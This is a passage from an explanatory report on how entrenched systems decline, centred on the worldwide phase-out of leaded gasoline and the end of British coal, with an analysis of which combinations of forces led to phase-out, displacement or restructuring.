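Refiners once added tetraethyl lead, a compound that makes engines run better, to nearly all the world's gasoline. Governments set out to remove it, and by 2021 they had eliminated it from gasoline for road vehicles in every country. People kept driving without it, so whether its removal counts as reversing a system depends on whether the system in question is leaded gasoline or road transport as a whole.

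### Why refiners chose lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. If the pressure is too high for the fuel, part of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This "knock" wastes fuel and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. A higher rating lets engineers build engines with higher compression, which get more power from each gallon.

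In 1921 researchers at GM found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. Alcohol could do the same job, as KPBS's *The World Has Finally Stopped Using Leaded Gasoline* (2021) points out, but it had to make up at least a tenth of the blend, whereas three grams of lead were enough for a gallon. GM could also patent the use of lead. In 1924 it set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive.

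Refiners used lead because it was cheap, according to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003). The paper also cites people's ignorance of the danger, which is hard to accept because doctors already knew that lead was a poison. Workers at all three plants making the additive became psychotic and died, according to *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (Needleman, 2000). At Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey, five men died within days in October 1924. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales in 1925.

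The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It also asked for further studies at public expense, because a few months of observation could not rule out harm from years of exposure. Sales resumed that year, and the government never carried out the studies.

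### The science for and against lead

For the next four decades, most data on lead poisoning came from the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which Ethyl, GM and the chemical company DuPont had helped to finance. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, and that the body excretes lead as fast as it absorbs it unless the dose is high. As evidence he cited Mexican farmers who lived far from traffic and still had lead in their bodies. But the farmers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were poor evidence of what occurs naturally.

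Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while using lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth, because lead from the air and his equipment kept contaminating his samples. He later found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones, and that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. He and his colleagues then showed that the lead in Greenland's ice had increased sharply after 1940.

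Patterson had shown how far lead had spread, but not that ordinary amounts were harmful. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman studied its effects on children by measuring the lead in their shed baby teeth, which store it for years, whereas blood mainly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after allowing for differences such as their parents' education. Two psychologists who had testified for companies in a lead pollution case accused him of misconduct in 1991, but a University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him. In 2005 a pooled analysis of 1,333 children from seven studies also linked lead to lower IQ, even at low levels of exposure.

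### How the catalytic converter divided the industry

The American phase-down began before Needleman published his IQ results, largely because of the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 per cent. Most of them turned to the converter, a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals. Exhaust gases react on the metal to form less harmful ones, but lead in the exhaust covers the metal and stops the reactions. Car makers that used converters therefore needed filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline.

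This set the car makers' interests against those of the additive makers. GM had owned half of Ethyl until 1962, when both of Ethyl's owners sold their shares, so GM no longer lost money if Ethyl did. By 1970 GM's president, Edward Cole, was asking refiners for unleaded fuel.

Refiners had little reason to make unleaded gasoline before cars needed it, and car makers could not sell those cars until drivers could buy the fuel. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broke this deadlock by ordering all but small filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974. It also required car makers to fit filler inlets too narrow for leaded-fuel nozzles. Catalytic converters became standard on 1975 models, and from then on almost every new car added to the demand for unleaded gasoline.

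### The American phase-down

In December 1973 the EPA issued a separate rule limiting the lead in gasoline to protect people's health. NRDC, an environmental group, had sued the agency the year before to make it act, according to the group's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*. Ethyl challenged the rule in court. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. Two of the three judges who first heard the case agreed. In March 1976 the full appeals court reversed their decision five to four, holding that the agency could act against a significant risk without proof of injury.

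The bans of the 1920s had followed a fierce public debate, but the court's majority wrote that people had only recently begun to appreciate such dangers. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* finds that none of the lawyers in the case knew about that debate.

Leaded gasoline contained about 3 grams of lead a gallon in 1970. The EPA postponed its limits on lead several times, eventually to October 1979. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) lists the limits that followed.

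| Date | Limit for most refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams a gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded gasoline (0.8 for a year if a refinery made enough extra unleaded) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline |
| January 1996 | No lead in gasoline for road vehicles |

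The 1979 limit gave refiners more incentive to make unleaded gasoline than to take lead out of leaded gasoline. A refinery could put 1 gram of lead in each leaded gallon if half its output was unleaded, and 2.5 grams if 80 per cent was.

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline. Health officials and environmental groups objected and, more surprisingly, some large refiners did too. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the politics of the phase-down, explains that refiners who had already paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel cared more about fair competition than about deregulation. Relaxing the rules would have given an advantage to refiners who had not invested. *Leading the Charge* and Newell and Rogers both describe how the large refiners' opposition helped reverse the administration's plan. By the mid-1980s only the additive makers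 and small refiners still opposed the phase-down.

The EPA then calculated whether a cut to 0.1 grams was worth the cost. Newell and Rogers give the agency's main estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

| Effect of the cut | Estimated value in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Medical care and remedial teaching for children | About $600 million |
| Less pollution of other kinds | $222 million |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | About $900 million |
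| Better fuel economy | About $200 million |
| Fewer cases of high blood pressure, heart attacks and strokes | More than $5 billion |
| Cost to refiners and their customers | $608 million |

The blood pressure estimate was the least certain. Without it, the benefits came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. The figure for children was probably too low, because it counted only the roughly 170,000 children with more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, at about $900 each for medical care and $2,600 for teaching. It gave no value to the IQ points that other children lost.

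Some of the benefit of cutting lead came from stopping drivers from damaging their catalytic converters. Leaded gasoline cost about 7 cents a gallon less, and many people put it in cars designed for unleaded. This also kept demand for leaded gasoline higher than old cars alone would have. The EPA stopped short of a complete ban because it feared that some old engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. Hardly any leaded gasoline was left when the ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

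The limits accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came mainly from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel.

### Trading lead credits

Small refineries often lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead. The 1982 rules therefore let a refinery exceed its lead limit if another refinery stayed below its own limit by the same amount.

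Suppose two refineries must each remove 100 grams of lead, which costs the first 1 cent a gram and the second 4 cents. If each removes its own share, they spend $5 in total. If the first removes all 200 grams, they remove the same amount of lead for $2. The second refinery can pay the first 2.5 cents a gram to remove its share. It then spends $2.50 instead of $4, and the first receives $2.50 for work that costs $1.

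Refiners usually paid less than 1 cent a gram for lead credits at first and 2 to 5 cents after 1985, when the EPA let them save credits for later. They saved 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency had expected, and used them in 1986 and 1987 to ease the drop in the limit to 0.1 grams a gallon. The share of lead traded rose from 7 per cent in the third quarter of 1983 to over half in the second quarter of 1987. Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester estimated in 1989 that trading had saved refiners hundreds of millions of dollars, but the figure is uncertain because nobody kept full records of prices.

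Kerr and Newell used records of 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 to study how the rules affected investment. They looked at isomerisation, a process that rearranges molecules in gasoline to raise its octane, because refiners had little reason to install it other than the rules. A 10 per cent increase in the strictness of the rules was associated with a 40 per cent increase in the rate at which refineries installed the equipment. Trading made refineries with low costs more likely to invest than those with high costs, which could buy credits instead.

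Economic theory predicts this, but the evidence is partly indirect. Kerr and Newell had complete trading records for only 77 refineries and had to estimate which of the others would have been sellers. They also did not test whether trading led to more investment overall. A fixed limit for every refinery might have produced more new equipment, at a higher cost.

Trading also created an unexpected business in blending alcohol into leaded gasoline. The lead limit applied to each gallon, so anyone who added alcohol could earn credits. Mixing 100 gallons of alcohol into 1,000 gallons of gasoline at the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon made 1,100 gallons with an average of 1 gram, which left the blender 110 grams of credits to sell. By early 1986, about 600 blenders, many of them large service stations, were reporting trades. Their reports were full of mistakes, which slowed the EPA's checks and made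 it easier to sell credits that didn't exist.

### What happened to Americans' blood

A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in gasoline. This helped persuade the EPA that gasoline was a major source of the lead in people's bodies. Mary Jean Brown, a lead specialist at Harvard, puts average blood lead in American children at about 8 micrograms per decilitre in 1986 and 0.9 by 2021 (quoted in Lobet 2021, *Finally, the end of leaded gas*). Gasoline does not explain the whole fall, because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans and the government banned lead in house paint in 1978.

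For many people these changes came too late. The Nation (2000) estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987.

### The rest of the world

Japan banned leaded gasoline in 1980, and Austria, Canada, Denmark and Sweden followed. But *The Fuels Campaign*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), counts 117 countries that still used it in 2002. That year UNEP formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles with partners including governments, oil companies, car makers and environmental groups. The partnership could not order anyone to change, so it offered advice, paid for blood tests and trained pump attendants to reassure drivers that unleaded fuel would not harm their cars.

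The campaign against leaded gasoline made its fastest progress in sub-Saharan Africa, where 25 countries had already agreed in Dakar in 2001 to phase out lead. UN News' *In environmental milestone, Sub-Saharan Africa free of leaded fuel* reports that only Sudan, of the region's 49 countries, had gone fully unleaded by 2002. All the others had switched by January 2006.

Countries that imported their gasoline could switch by ordering a different product, whereas those with refineries had to pay for new equipment. Kenya had a refinery that also supplied its neighbours. Rob de Jong, who led UNEP's work on the campaign, told Lobet that his team therefore began with Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania. These countries told Kenya that they would buy elsewhere unless it supplied unleaded gasoline. PCFV's *Sub-Saharan Africa Lead Matrix* (2009) shows that Botswana, by contrast, depended on South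 African fuel and had to wait until South Africa switched in 2006.

The partnership aimed to end the use of leaded gasoline worldwide by 2008 and missed that target by 13 years. De Jong blamed the delay on war in countries such as Iraq, Yemen and Afghanistan, and on bribery. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*, Innospec was the world's only maker of tetraethyl lead when it pleaded guilty in March 2010. It admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia so that they would keep buying the additive. In 2006 it also paid $150,000 to stop Iraq from approving a competing product.

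SEC (2010), a statement by the American securities regulator, alleges that Innospec paid about $6.3 million in bribes, promised another $2.9 million and made $60.1 million in profit on the resulting contracts. The company settled with American and British authorities for $40.2 million, about two-thirds of that profit. De Jong thought the stockpiles did lasting damage because a large supply of the additive gave a refinery a reason to keep selling leaded fuel.

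By 2016 only Algeria, Iraq and Yemen still used leaded gasoline. Algeria used up its stockpile in July 2021, and its filling stations were the last in the world to sell leaded fuel for cars.

### How firm are the UN's figures?

UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) said that the end of leaded gasoline would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. In news reports, KPBS presented the 1.2 million as deaths already prevented, while Lobet linked them to Algeria using up its stockpile.

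Both numbers come from a study that UNEP commissioned from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield of California State University, Northridge. They published it in 2011, ten years before Algeria switched. They estimated that removing leaded gasoline from the whole world prevents 1.2 million deaths a year, including 125,000 among children. Most of that removal had already happened by 2011. Algeria has about 0.6 per cent of the world's people, so its proportional share would be about 7,000 avoided deaths a year.

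Few countries had measured the effects of their own phase-outs, so any worldwide total had to be extrapolated from those that had, mainly the United States. The $2.45 trillion combines the value of better health, less crime and higher earnings from higher IQs. It equals 4.27 per cent of the world's annual output, according to LEAD Action News (2013). In *聯合國十年有成 含鉛汽油即將走入歷史*, published by Taiwan's Environmental Information Center, Hatfield recalled that the first draft's results had seemed "too good to be true". He said he and Tsai then found independent support for them.

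The reduction in crime is the most doubtful of the claimed benefits. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* lists 58 million averted crimes. Lead may well make people more impulsive, but many other things that affect crime rates changed in the same decades. A 2022 review by Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro found signs that journals had favoured studies reporting a strong link between lead and crime. They estimated that falling lead exposure explained 7 to 28 per cent of the drop in American homicides.

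The number of deaths is also uncertain, because about nine in ten of them are adults, and the evidence about adults was mostly indirect in 2011. Researchers knew that people with more lead in their blood had higher blood pressure and died earlier, but these people also tended to be poorer. In *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) describe their estimates as the first causal evidence linking leaded gasoline to adult deaths. American stock car racing organisations gave up leaded fuel in 2007, though it was still legal for racing, and death rates among elderly people near the racetracks then fell. This makes it more likely that the phase-out saved many adult lives, but it can't confirm a total of 1.2 million.

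The estimated cost of lead exposure seems to depend heavily on what a study counts. Teresa Attina and Leonardo Trasande counted only the earnings that children in low- and middle-income countries lose because lead, from any source, lowers their IQs. They used a statistical model to predict blood lead where no measurements existed, according to NYU Langone Health's *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- & Middle-Income Countries*, and arrived at a total of $977 billion, or 1.2 per cent of world output. LEEP's *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?* repeated the calculation with newer data and got $906 billion, or 0.68 per cent. These figures measure the harm that remained after most countries had switched to unleaded gasoline, so they don't contradict the UN's. They show that lead from other sources, such as paint and pipes, is still costly.

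### Leaded aviation fuel

In late 2026 small aeroplanes with piston engines still burn leaded gasoline, while jets burn kerosene, which contains no lead. The usual leaded kind, 100LL (LL stands for "low lead"), contains up to about 2 grams of lead a gallon, some twenty times the American limit for cars in 1986. About 167,000 American aircraft relied on leaded fuel in the late 2010s, according to the Green Science Policy Institute.

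Many piston-engine aeroplanes could use unleaded gasoline with a lower octane rating. The rest have high-compression engines that need 100-octane fuel. They fly more and burn most of the aviation gasoline. Knock during take-off can destroy an engine, so pilots are wary of substitutes. Aeroplanes also have no catalytic converters, so their engine makers have never needed unleaded fuel as car makers did.

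In October 2023 the EPA found that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The finding requires the government to write rules but does not itself ban leaded fuel. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel, G100UL, for all piston-engine aeroplanes in 2022. Few airports sell it, and some owners have reported damage to paint and fuel-tank sealant.

In 2024 Congress required airports that had sold leaded aviation gasoline in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an approved unleaded replacement that suits nearly all piston aircraft. For Alaska, the date is 2032. California will ban sales of leaded aviation gasoline from January 2031.

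## Which forces overcame momentum, and in what combinations?

American car makers and large refiners stopped defending leaded gasoline years before the government banned it. This kind of desertion is central to research on declining industries, where "destabilisation" means the process in which outside pressure weakens incumbents' commitment to their own system.

### How pressure weakens commitment

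In *The destabilisation of existing regimes* (2013), the innovation researchers Bruno Turnheim and Frank Geels set out the best-known model of this process. In their model, outside pressure on an industry grows, the industry responds, and it gradually loses its commitment to the established way of doing things. Isoaho and Markard, in *The politics of technology decline*, summarise how the pressure works: less money comes in, the public and politicians withdraw their support, and the people who run the industry lose faith in it.

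An industry is in most danger when its economic and political problems coincide. An unpopular industry that is still profitable can pay for lobbying and cleaner equipment, and an unprofitable one that is still popular can ask for a subsidy.

In a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's collection *Technologies in Decline* (2023), Turnheim writes that incumbents can deny or deflect pressures early on, while these are weak or pull in different directions. If the pressures grow and align, and somebody develops an alternative, incumbents may start to diversify and eventually abandon the old business. Turnheim stresses that this sequence is neither predictable nor inevitable. An industry can also recover, change direction or lose only part of its business.

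### British coal, 1913–2024

Turnheim and Geels tested the model on British coal, which they followed from 1913 to 1967. Their *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions* (2012) covers the industry up to 1997. The figures in this table are rounded from British government statistics.

| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Mineworkers | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 292 | 1.1 million | Highest output ever |
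| 1947 | 200 | 700,000 | Government nationalises the mines |
| 1957 | 227 | 700,000 | Oil begins to take coal's customers |
| 1967 | 175 | 400,000 | Government plans for a smaller industry |
| 1983 | 119 | 200,000 | Last full year before the miners' strike |
| 1990 | 93 | 60,000 | Government begins to privatise electricity |
| 2015 | 9 | 2,000 | Last three large deep mines close |
| 2024 | 0.1 | A few hundred | Last coal-fired power station closes |

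Britain exported about a third of its coal in 1913 and lost much of that trade after the First World War. The mine owners responded by cutting wages, which led to the long stoppage of 1926, and a law of 1930 let them share out sales by quota. They were still trying to defend the industry rather than leave it. The government nationalised the mines in 1947, but it also wanted more coal because the country was short of fuel.

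The British coal industry came under both economic and political pressure in the late 1950s. Oil was cheap, the railways were giving up steam, and the Clean Air Act of 1956 restricted smoky fires in cities after a smog had killed thousands of Londoners. In 1967 the government published a fuel policy that accepted a much smaller coal industry. By then, output had fallen by almost a quarter in ten years and employment by more than 40 per cent.

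The pressure eased after the oil shock of 1973, and the government backed a plan to invest in new mines. Conservative governments reversed this policy from 1979, and the miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures in 1985. Chapman, in *The Policy Processes and the Decline of the British Deep-mined Coal Industry*, argues that historians have given too much weight to markets and labour disputes and too little to these policy changes. The unions were also losing strength. *Fighting for the Soul of Coal*, a study of colliery closures, finds that some regions lost far more pits than others, which changed the unions' politics. Machines also reduced the number of miners. Output fell by 59 per cent between 1957 and 1990, but employment fell by about 91 per cent, so the number of voters with jobs in coal fell faster than coal sales.

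By 1990 power stations were buying most of the coal. The newly privatised electricity industry built gas-fired stations, which were cheaper and quick to construct, and coal's share of electricity fell from 65 per cent in 1990 to 32 per cent in 2000. It then rose and fell with fuel prices for more than a decade. *The destabilisation of existing regimes in socio-technical transitions* (Turnheim, 2012) extended the story to 2011 and ended its summary of this last case with the words "Possible revival?" Coal-fired generation jumped in 2012, but by 2017 coal's share had fallen to 7 per cent. The model describes how commitment weakens, but it did not show in 2012 that coal was about to collapse.

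Isoaho and Markard studied how *The Guardian* reported the arguments over coal between 2000 and 2017. Power companies and governments had defended coal by promising "clean coal" power stations that would capture their carbon dioxide. That promise failed while wind power was growing quickly, and a British tax on carbon and European pollution limits made old stations less profitable. The companies then stopped resisting, and eight stations closed between 2012 and 2016. One newspaper is a limited source for what companies thought, but the closures are consistent with this account.

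In 2015 the British government announced that it would end coal-fired electricity by 2025. The last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Britain still used 948,000 tonnes of coal in 2025, none of it for electricity, according to the official energy statistics (DUKES, *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases*, 2026).

### How incumbents resist and governments intervene

Turnheim's chapter distinguishes four kinds of power that incumbents use to resist change, and the older cases include examples of each. Instrumental power consists of money, skills and access to officials, which AT&T used when it drafted the Defense Secretary's letter in its favour. Discursive power shapes how people discuss a problem, as Robert Kehoe did by insisting that lead occurs naturally in the body. Incumbents use material power when they improve the old technology to make a new one seem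 unnecessary, which was the purpose of "clean coal". Institutional power comes from established rules and habits of government. American electric utilities relied on it when they argued that customers should pay for unwanted power stations because state commissions had approved them.

Governments can intervene directly through bans, limits, taxes and the removal of subsidies. Turnheim thinks these measures rarely work on their own, because opponents go to court, win exemptions or delay enforcement, as happened with the American limits on lead. Governments can also weaken the opposition by compensating owners, retraining workers or changing who owns the industry. American states compensated owners when they restructured electricity supply. But compensation without conditions can keep the old business alive, and retraining achieves little where there are no other jobs.

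The chapter adds experimental programmes, which try out new arrangements in one place such as a coal region, and civic action such as boycotts, protests and campaigns to make investors sell their shares. There is much less experience with experimental programmes than with bans or compensation. Turnheim bases these judgements on case studies and does not count how often each kind of intervention succeeded.

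### Seven forces

Seven forces cover most of what happened in the cases:

- Rival technology: another way to provide the service, or part of it.
- Rising cost or loss of finance: the owners can't earn or borrow enough to keep building.
- Rules on a component: a public authority regulates one part of the system, such as an additive, a fare or a connection, without banning the whole.
- Litigation: somebody asks a court to stop a practice, divide a company or make a regulator act.
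- Political coalition: groups with different interests press for the same change in policy.
- Accident or loss of legitimacy: an event or discovery makes the public doubt that the system is safe or fair.
- Defection: firms that supported the system stop doing so, or begin to gain from its end.

The next table applies them to six systems that lost momentum and six attempts that failed. Two of the failed attempts were against systems that later lost momentum. "Part" means a force was weak, arrived late or affected only some of the system.

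| Case | Rival | Cost | Rules | Litigation | Coalition | Legitimacy | Defection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetcars, from 1917 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Displaced |
| Nuclear orders, 1974–78 | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Stalled |
| Bell System, 1974–84 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part | Restructured |
| Electricity monopoly, 1978–2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | Restructured in some states |
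| US leaded gasoline, 1970–96 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Phased out |
| British coal, 1957–2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Displaced, then phased out |
| US leaded gasoline, 1924–26 | Part | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Sales resumed |
| AT&T, 1949–56 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Left intact |
| IBM, 1969–82 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Not broken up |
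| Microsoft, 1998–2001 | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Not broken up |
| Google, 2020–26 | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Not broken up |
| Meta, 2020–25 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Not broken up |

The entries are judgements, and another reader might change several of them. For example, nuclear power gets only "Part" for a rival because coal-fired stations were an alternative, but utilities cancelled many of those too.

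A table like this works as a truth table, which lists combinations of conditions and their results. A force present in every success may be necessary, but if it also appears in failures, it isn't enough on its own.

A rival, rules on a component, and defection each appear at least partly in every success. Rivals and rules also appear in some of the failures, but defection appears in none. Computer makers kept selling Windows, Apple kept taking Google's payments, and in 1926 GM and Standard Oil still owned the company that sold the lead additive.

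Defection is also the hardest force to separate from its result. A streetcar company that switches to buses defects and closes a line in the same decision. Defection counts as a cause only if it comes before the result, as it did when GM's president asked for unleaded fuel in 1970, before the EPA required filling stations to sell it. At AT&T, defection was partly an effect of the lawsuit, which the company seemed likely to lose. Other forces therefore often act through defection, which is consistent with Turnheim and Geels's model.

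Litigation was present in five of the six failures but in only three of the successes, and only partly in one of those. It was the only force against AT&T in 1949, and the company kept Western Electric. In the lawsuits over leaded gasoline, the plaintiffs asked judges only to make the EPA act or to stop it from acting, not to redesign an industry.

A new technology can take customers from an incumbent while also protecting it from a breakup. Buses helped end the streetcar, but competition from TikTok helped Meta stay whole, because it led the judge to conclude that Meta had no monopoly. The growth of smaller computers likewise weakened the antitrust case against IBM.

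No force was enough by itself in any of the twelve cases. Every success has at least three full "Yes" entries and no failure has more than two. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to find more forces in the successes.

### Combinations that led to each outcome

The combination of forces varied with the outcome. In the two cases of displacement, streetcars and British coal, the system faced both a rival technology and financial trouble, and its operators then switched. A rival mattered less in the stall in nuclear orders, because slower demand let utilities build fewer power stations.

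The restructurings of the telephone and electricity industries both depended on rules that let newcomers use the incumbent's network, and on terms the incumbent could accept. AT&T was released from its 1956 decree, and electric utilities recovered the cost of their old investments. The phase-out of leaded gasoline in the United States resulted from a combination of evidence of harm, car makers' need for unleaded fuel, and rules that required refiners to supply it.

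Two of the failures strengthen this explanation because they allow a comparison within the same system. Leaded gasoline survived the scandal of 1924, when GM profited from lead, but gave way once GM needed unleaded fuel. AT&T survived one lawsuit when it had no competitors in long-distance service, but was broken up after a later one, when it had some. Much else had changed in both cases, so these comparisons support the explanation but don't prove it.

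### Did there always have to be an affordable substitute?

A much larger sample exists for electricity. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) looked for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which the use of coal, oil or gas for power fell in any of 105 countries, in larger regions or worldwide. To compare these falls, they divided each by the average total electricity supply over the period. If a country cuts coal power from 150 to 50 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) while its total supply averages 400, the decline is 25 per cent, although coal power itself has fallen by two-thirds.

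The study found 245 such episodes. Including recent national pledges to give up coal, 147 involved a decline of more than 5 per cent. The study examined 43 episodes in larger systems, which produced over 100 terawatt-hours a year.

Smaller systems declined fastest. Of the 11 declines of more than 30 per cent, 10 took place in countries that produced less than 50 terawatt-hours a year. British coal fell by 30 per cent between 2007 and 2017, the fastest decline in any country that produced between 100 and 1,000 terawatt-hours. American coal fell by 19 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The only notable decline worldwide was in oil, which fell by 5 per cent between 1977 and 1987. This is consistent with Hughes's idea that a larger mass is harder to redirect. Vinichenko and colleagues suggest that large systems contain more varied power stations, regions and political interests, so the same pressure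 rarely affects all of them at once.

Almost every decline in the larger systems involved a substitute. Coal and nuclear power replaced oil after the price shocks of the 1970s, gas replaced coal in Britain and later in the United States, and wind and solar power contributed more recently. Demand also stagnated or fell in several recent cases, but falling demand was the main cause only after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The region's total electricity supply shrank by more than a quarter between 1988 and 1998.

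People will give up a service's main technology on a large scale only if they can get the service another way or need much less of it. The substitute can be more expensive at first if somebody can pay the difference. The French state backed expensive reactors to replace oil, and American refiners and drivers paid to remove lead from gasoline.

A government can also act before a substitute is widely on sale, as the EPA did when it ordered the sale of unleaded gasoline. *From terminating to transforming* (2021) criticises debates on phase-outs for concentrating on substitution and neglecting how phase-outs and innovation affect each other. A credible deadline can give firms a reason to develop the replacement, but the government is betting that they will succeed.

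Some practices can be restricted with hardly any substitute. Smokers banned from smoking indoors, for example, can go outside. But such rules usually restrict where or how people do something, which is easier than removing a fuel or network that millions of people depend on.

### What research on phase-outs covers

Leaded gasoline is typical of the phase-outs researchers study. *Phase-out*, by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, reviewed 870 publications from 1970 to 2021. Of these, 61 per cent concerned substances such as lead or ozone-depleting chemicals, 31 per cent technologies such as nuclear power plants, and 5 per cent processes such as burning crop waste. Researchers consistently describe phase-outs as dependent on state authority and planning, although voluntary and market-based measures have become more common.

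The review counts publications, not phase-outs, and a well-known case can appear in dozens of papers, so it can't show how often phase-outs succeed. Some of the more than 120 targets are only proposals, such as ending the use of kerosene in air transport. ENB's *Can Global Chemicals Governance Help Phaseouts in Other Sectors?* calls phase-outs of harmful substances "surprisingly effective" once governments have agreed on them, but a study of treaties leaves out every substance on which governments could not agree.

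### The problem of choosing cases that declined

Most of the cases in the table are subject to selection bias. Historians write about streetcars and leaded gasoline because they disappeared. Suppose 100 mature systems each face a strong rival and only 10 decline. Someone who studies only those 10 will find a rival every time and may conclude that rivals bring systems down, even though the other 90 survived. The failed breakups correct this bias for litigation, because they include unsuccessful lawsuits. Nobody has made a similar list of mature systems that survived a scandal, a cost crisis or a hostile coalition.

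Vinichenko and colleagues avoid part of the problem by searching the records of every country above a certain size. But they too looked for declines, so they can identify what accompanied a decline but not how often the same conditions failed to produce one. Their episodes also overlap, since the fall in British coal is part of the fall they record for the industrial countries as a group.

The small number of cases is a further limit. Seven forces that are either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases can show at most twelve of them. A force's presence in every success is also weak evidence that it was necessary, because it could easily be a coincidence. Suppose that none of the seven forces was related to decline and that each was present, independently of the others, in 80 per cent of all systems. Each would have a 26 per cent chance of appearing in all six successes,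 and there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

The forces are not independent either. Lighter safety rules for nuclear plants, for example, might also have changed the entry for cost, so nobody can work out the effect of one force by deleting its column. The table also doesn't record whether an accident came before a decline or, like Three Mile Island, after it had begun.

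## Were these systems reversed or only rearranged?

A mature system can survive the loss of customers, owners or a fuel additive. Sovacool and colleagues conclude that over the past century fully established systems "rarely undergo full decline or displacement". They argue that apparent dismantling is usually reconfiguration, and the service continues. They add that one system's decline may be another's successful reconfiguration, so the same events can often fit either description.

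The history of American and British telephony has been read as a rearrangement, in which control of the system changed hands but people kept making telephone calls. In the 1970s and 1980s, large business customers and data-processing companies pushed for deregulation, while telephone companies, equipment makers and trade unions resisted it. The result was a hybrid system in which different operators run overlapping local networks that feed traffic into high-capacity hubs.

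### Reconfiguration and unravelling

Sovacool and colleagues borrow three kinds of reconfiguration from the technology scholar Jane Summerton. In territorial reconfiguration, operators connect separate regional or national networks and make their equipment compatible. This process can reverse, as when the Cold War cut transport and energy links across the middle of Europe. Functional reconfiguration combines complementary parts of different systems, such as railways and telegraphs. In organisational reconfiguration, a monopoly's institutional borders blur while its territory and function stay the same.

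American electricity restructuring was mostly organisational, since independent companies took over power stations that fed the same wires. The breakup of the Bell System fits that description less well. Summerton argued that organisations link their systems in ways that let them pool resources without giving up control, but AT&T gave up its local companies under pressure from a lawsuit, so her scheme describes the later telephone mergers better than the breakup.

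In a chapter of his collection with Stegmaier, Zahar Koretsky offers a way to recognise real decline. He treats a technology as a combination of materials (including factories and spare parts), skills, and meanings (including laws and public opinion), which people link whenever they make or use it. He describes decline as the "unravelling" of these links, which can be seen when people use the technology less often and in fewer places.

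Koretsky calls a decline weak if people have stopped using a technology but all three strands survive. Hardly anyone makes writing ink by hand, for example, but the recipes and ingredients are still available. In a strong decline, at least one strand is missing and somebody would have to recreate it. The Soviet Union's Ural computers came close to a strong decline. They were widely used in the 1960s, but their chief designer left, other engineers followed him, and the government moved resources to a rival series. The only intact Ural is now in a museum.

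Weak declines are easier to undo. American government funding for cloud seeding, which aims to make clouds produce rain, fell sharply after the press revealed its military use in Vietnam and a 1977 treaty banned such uses. Small state and private projects preserved the skills. By 2010, Americans were seeding at least twice the area they had in the earlier peak years, although an observer in 1985 might reasonably have called the technology finished.

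Koretsky bases his scheme on only three cases and admits that strong decline is almost impossible to prove, because someone may still have the parts or the knowledge. The scheme is still useful for asking what a revival would need.

### Four tests

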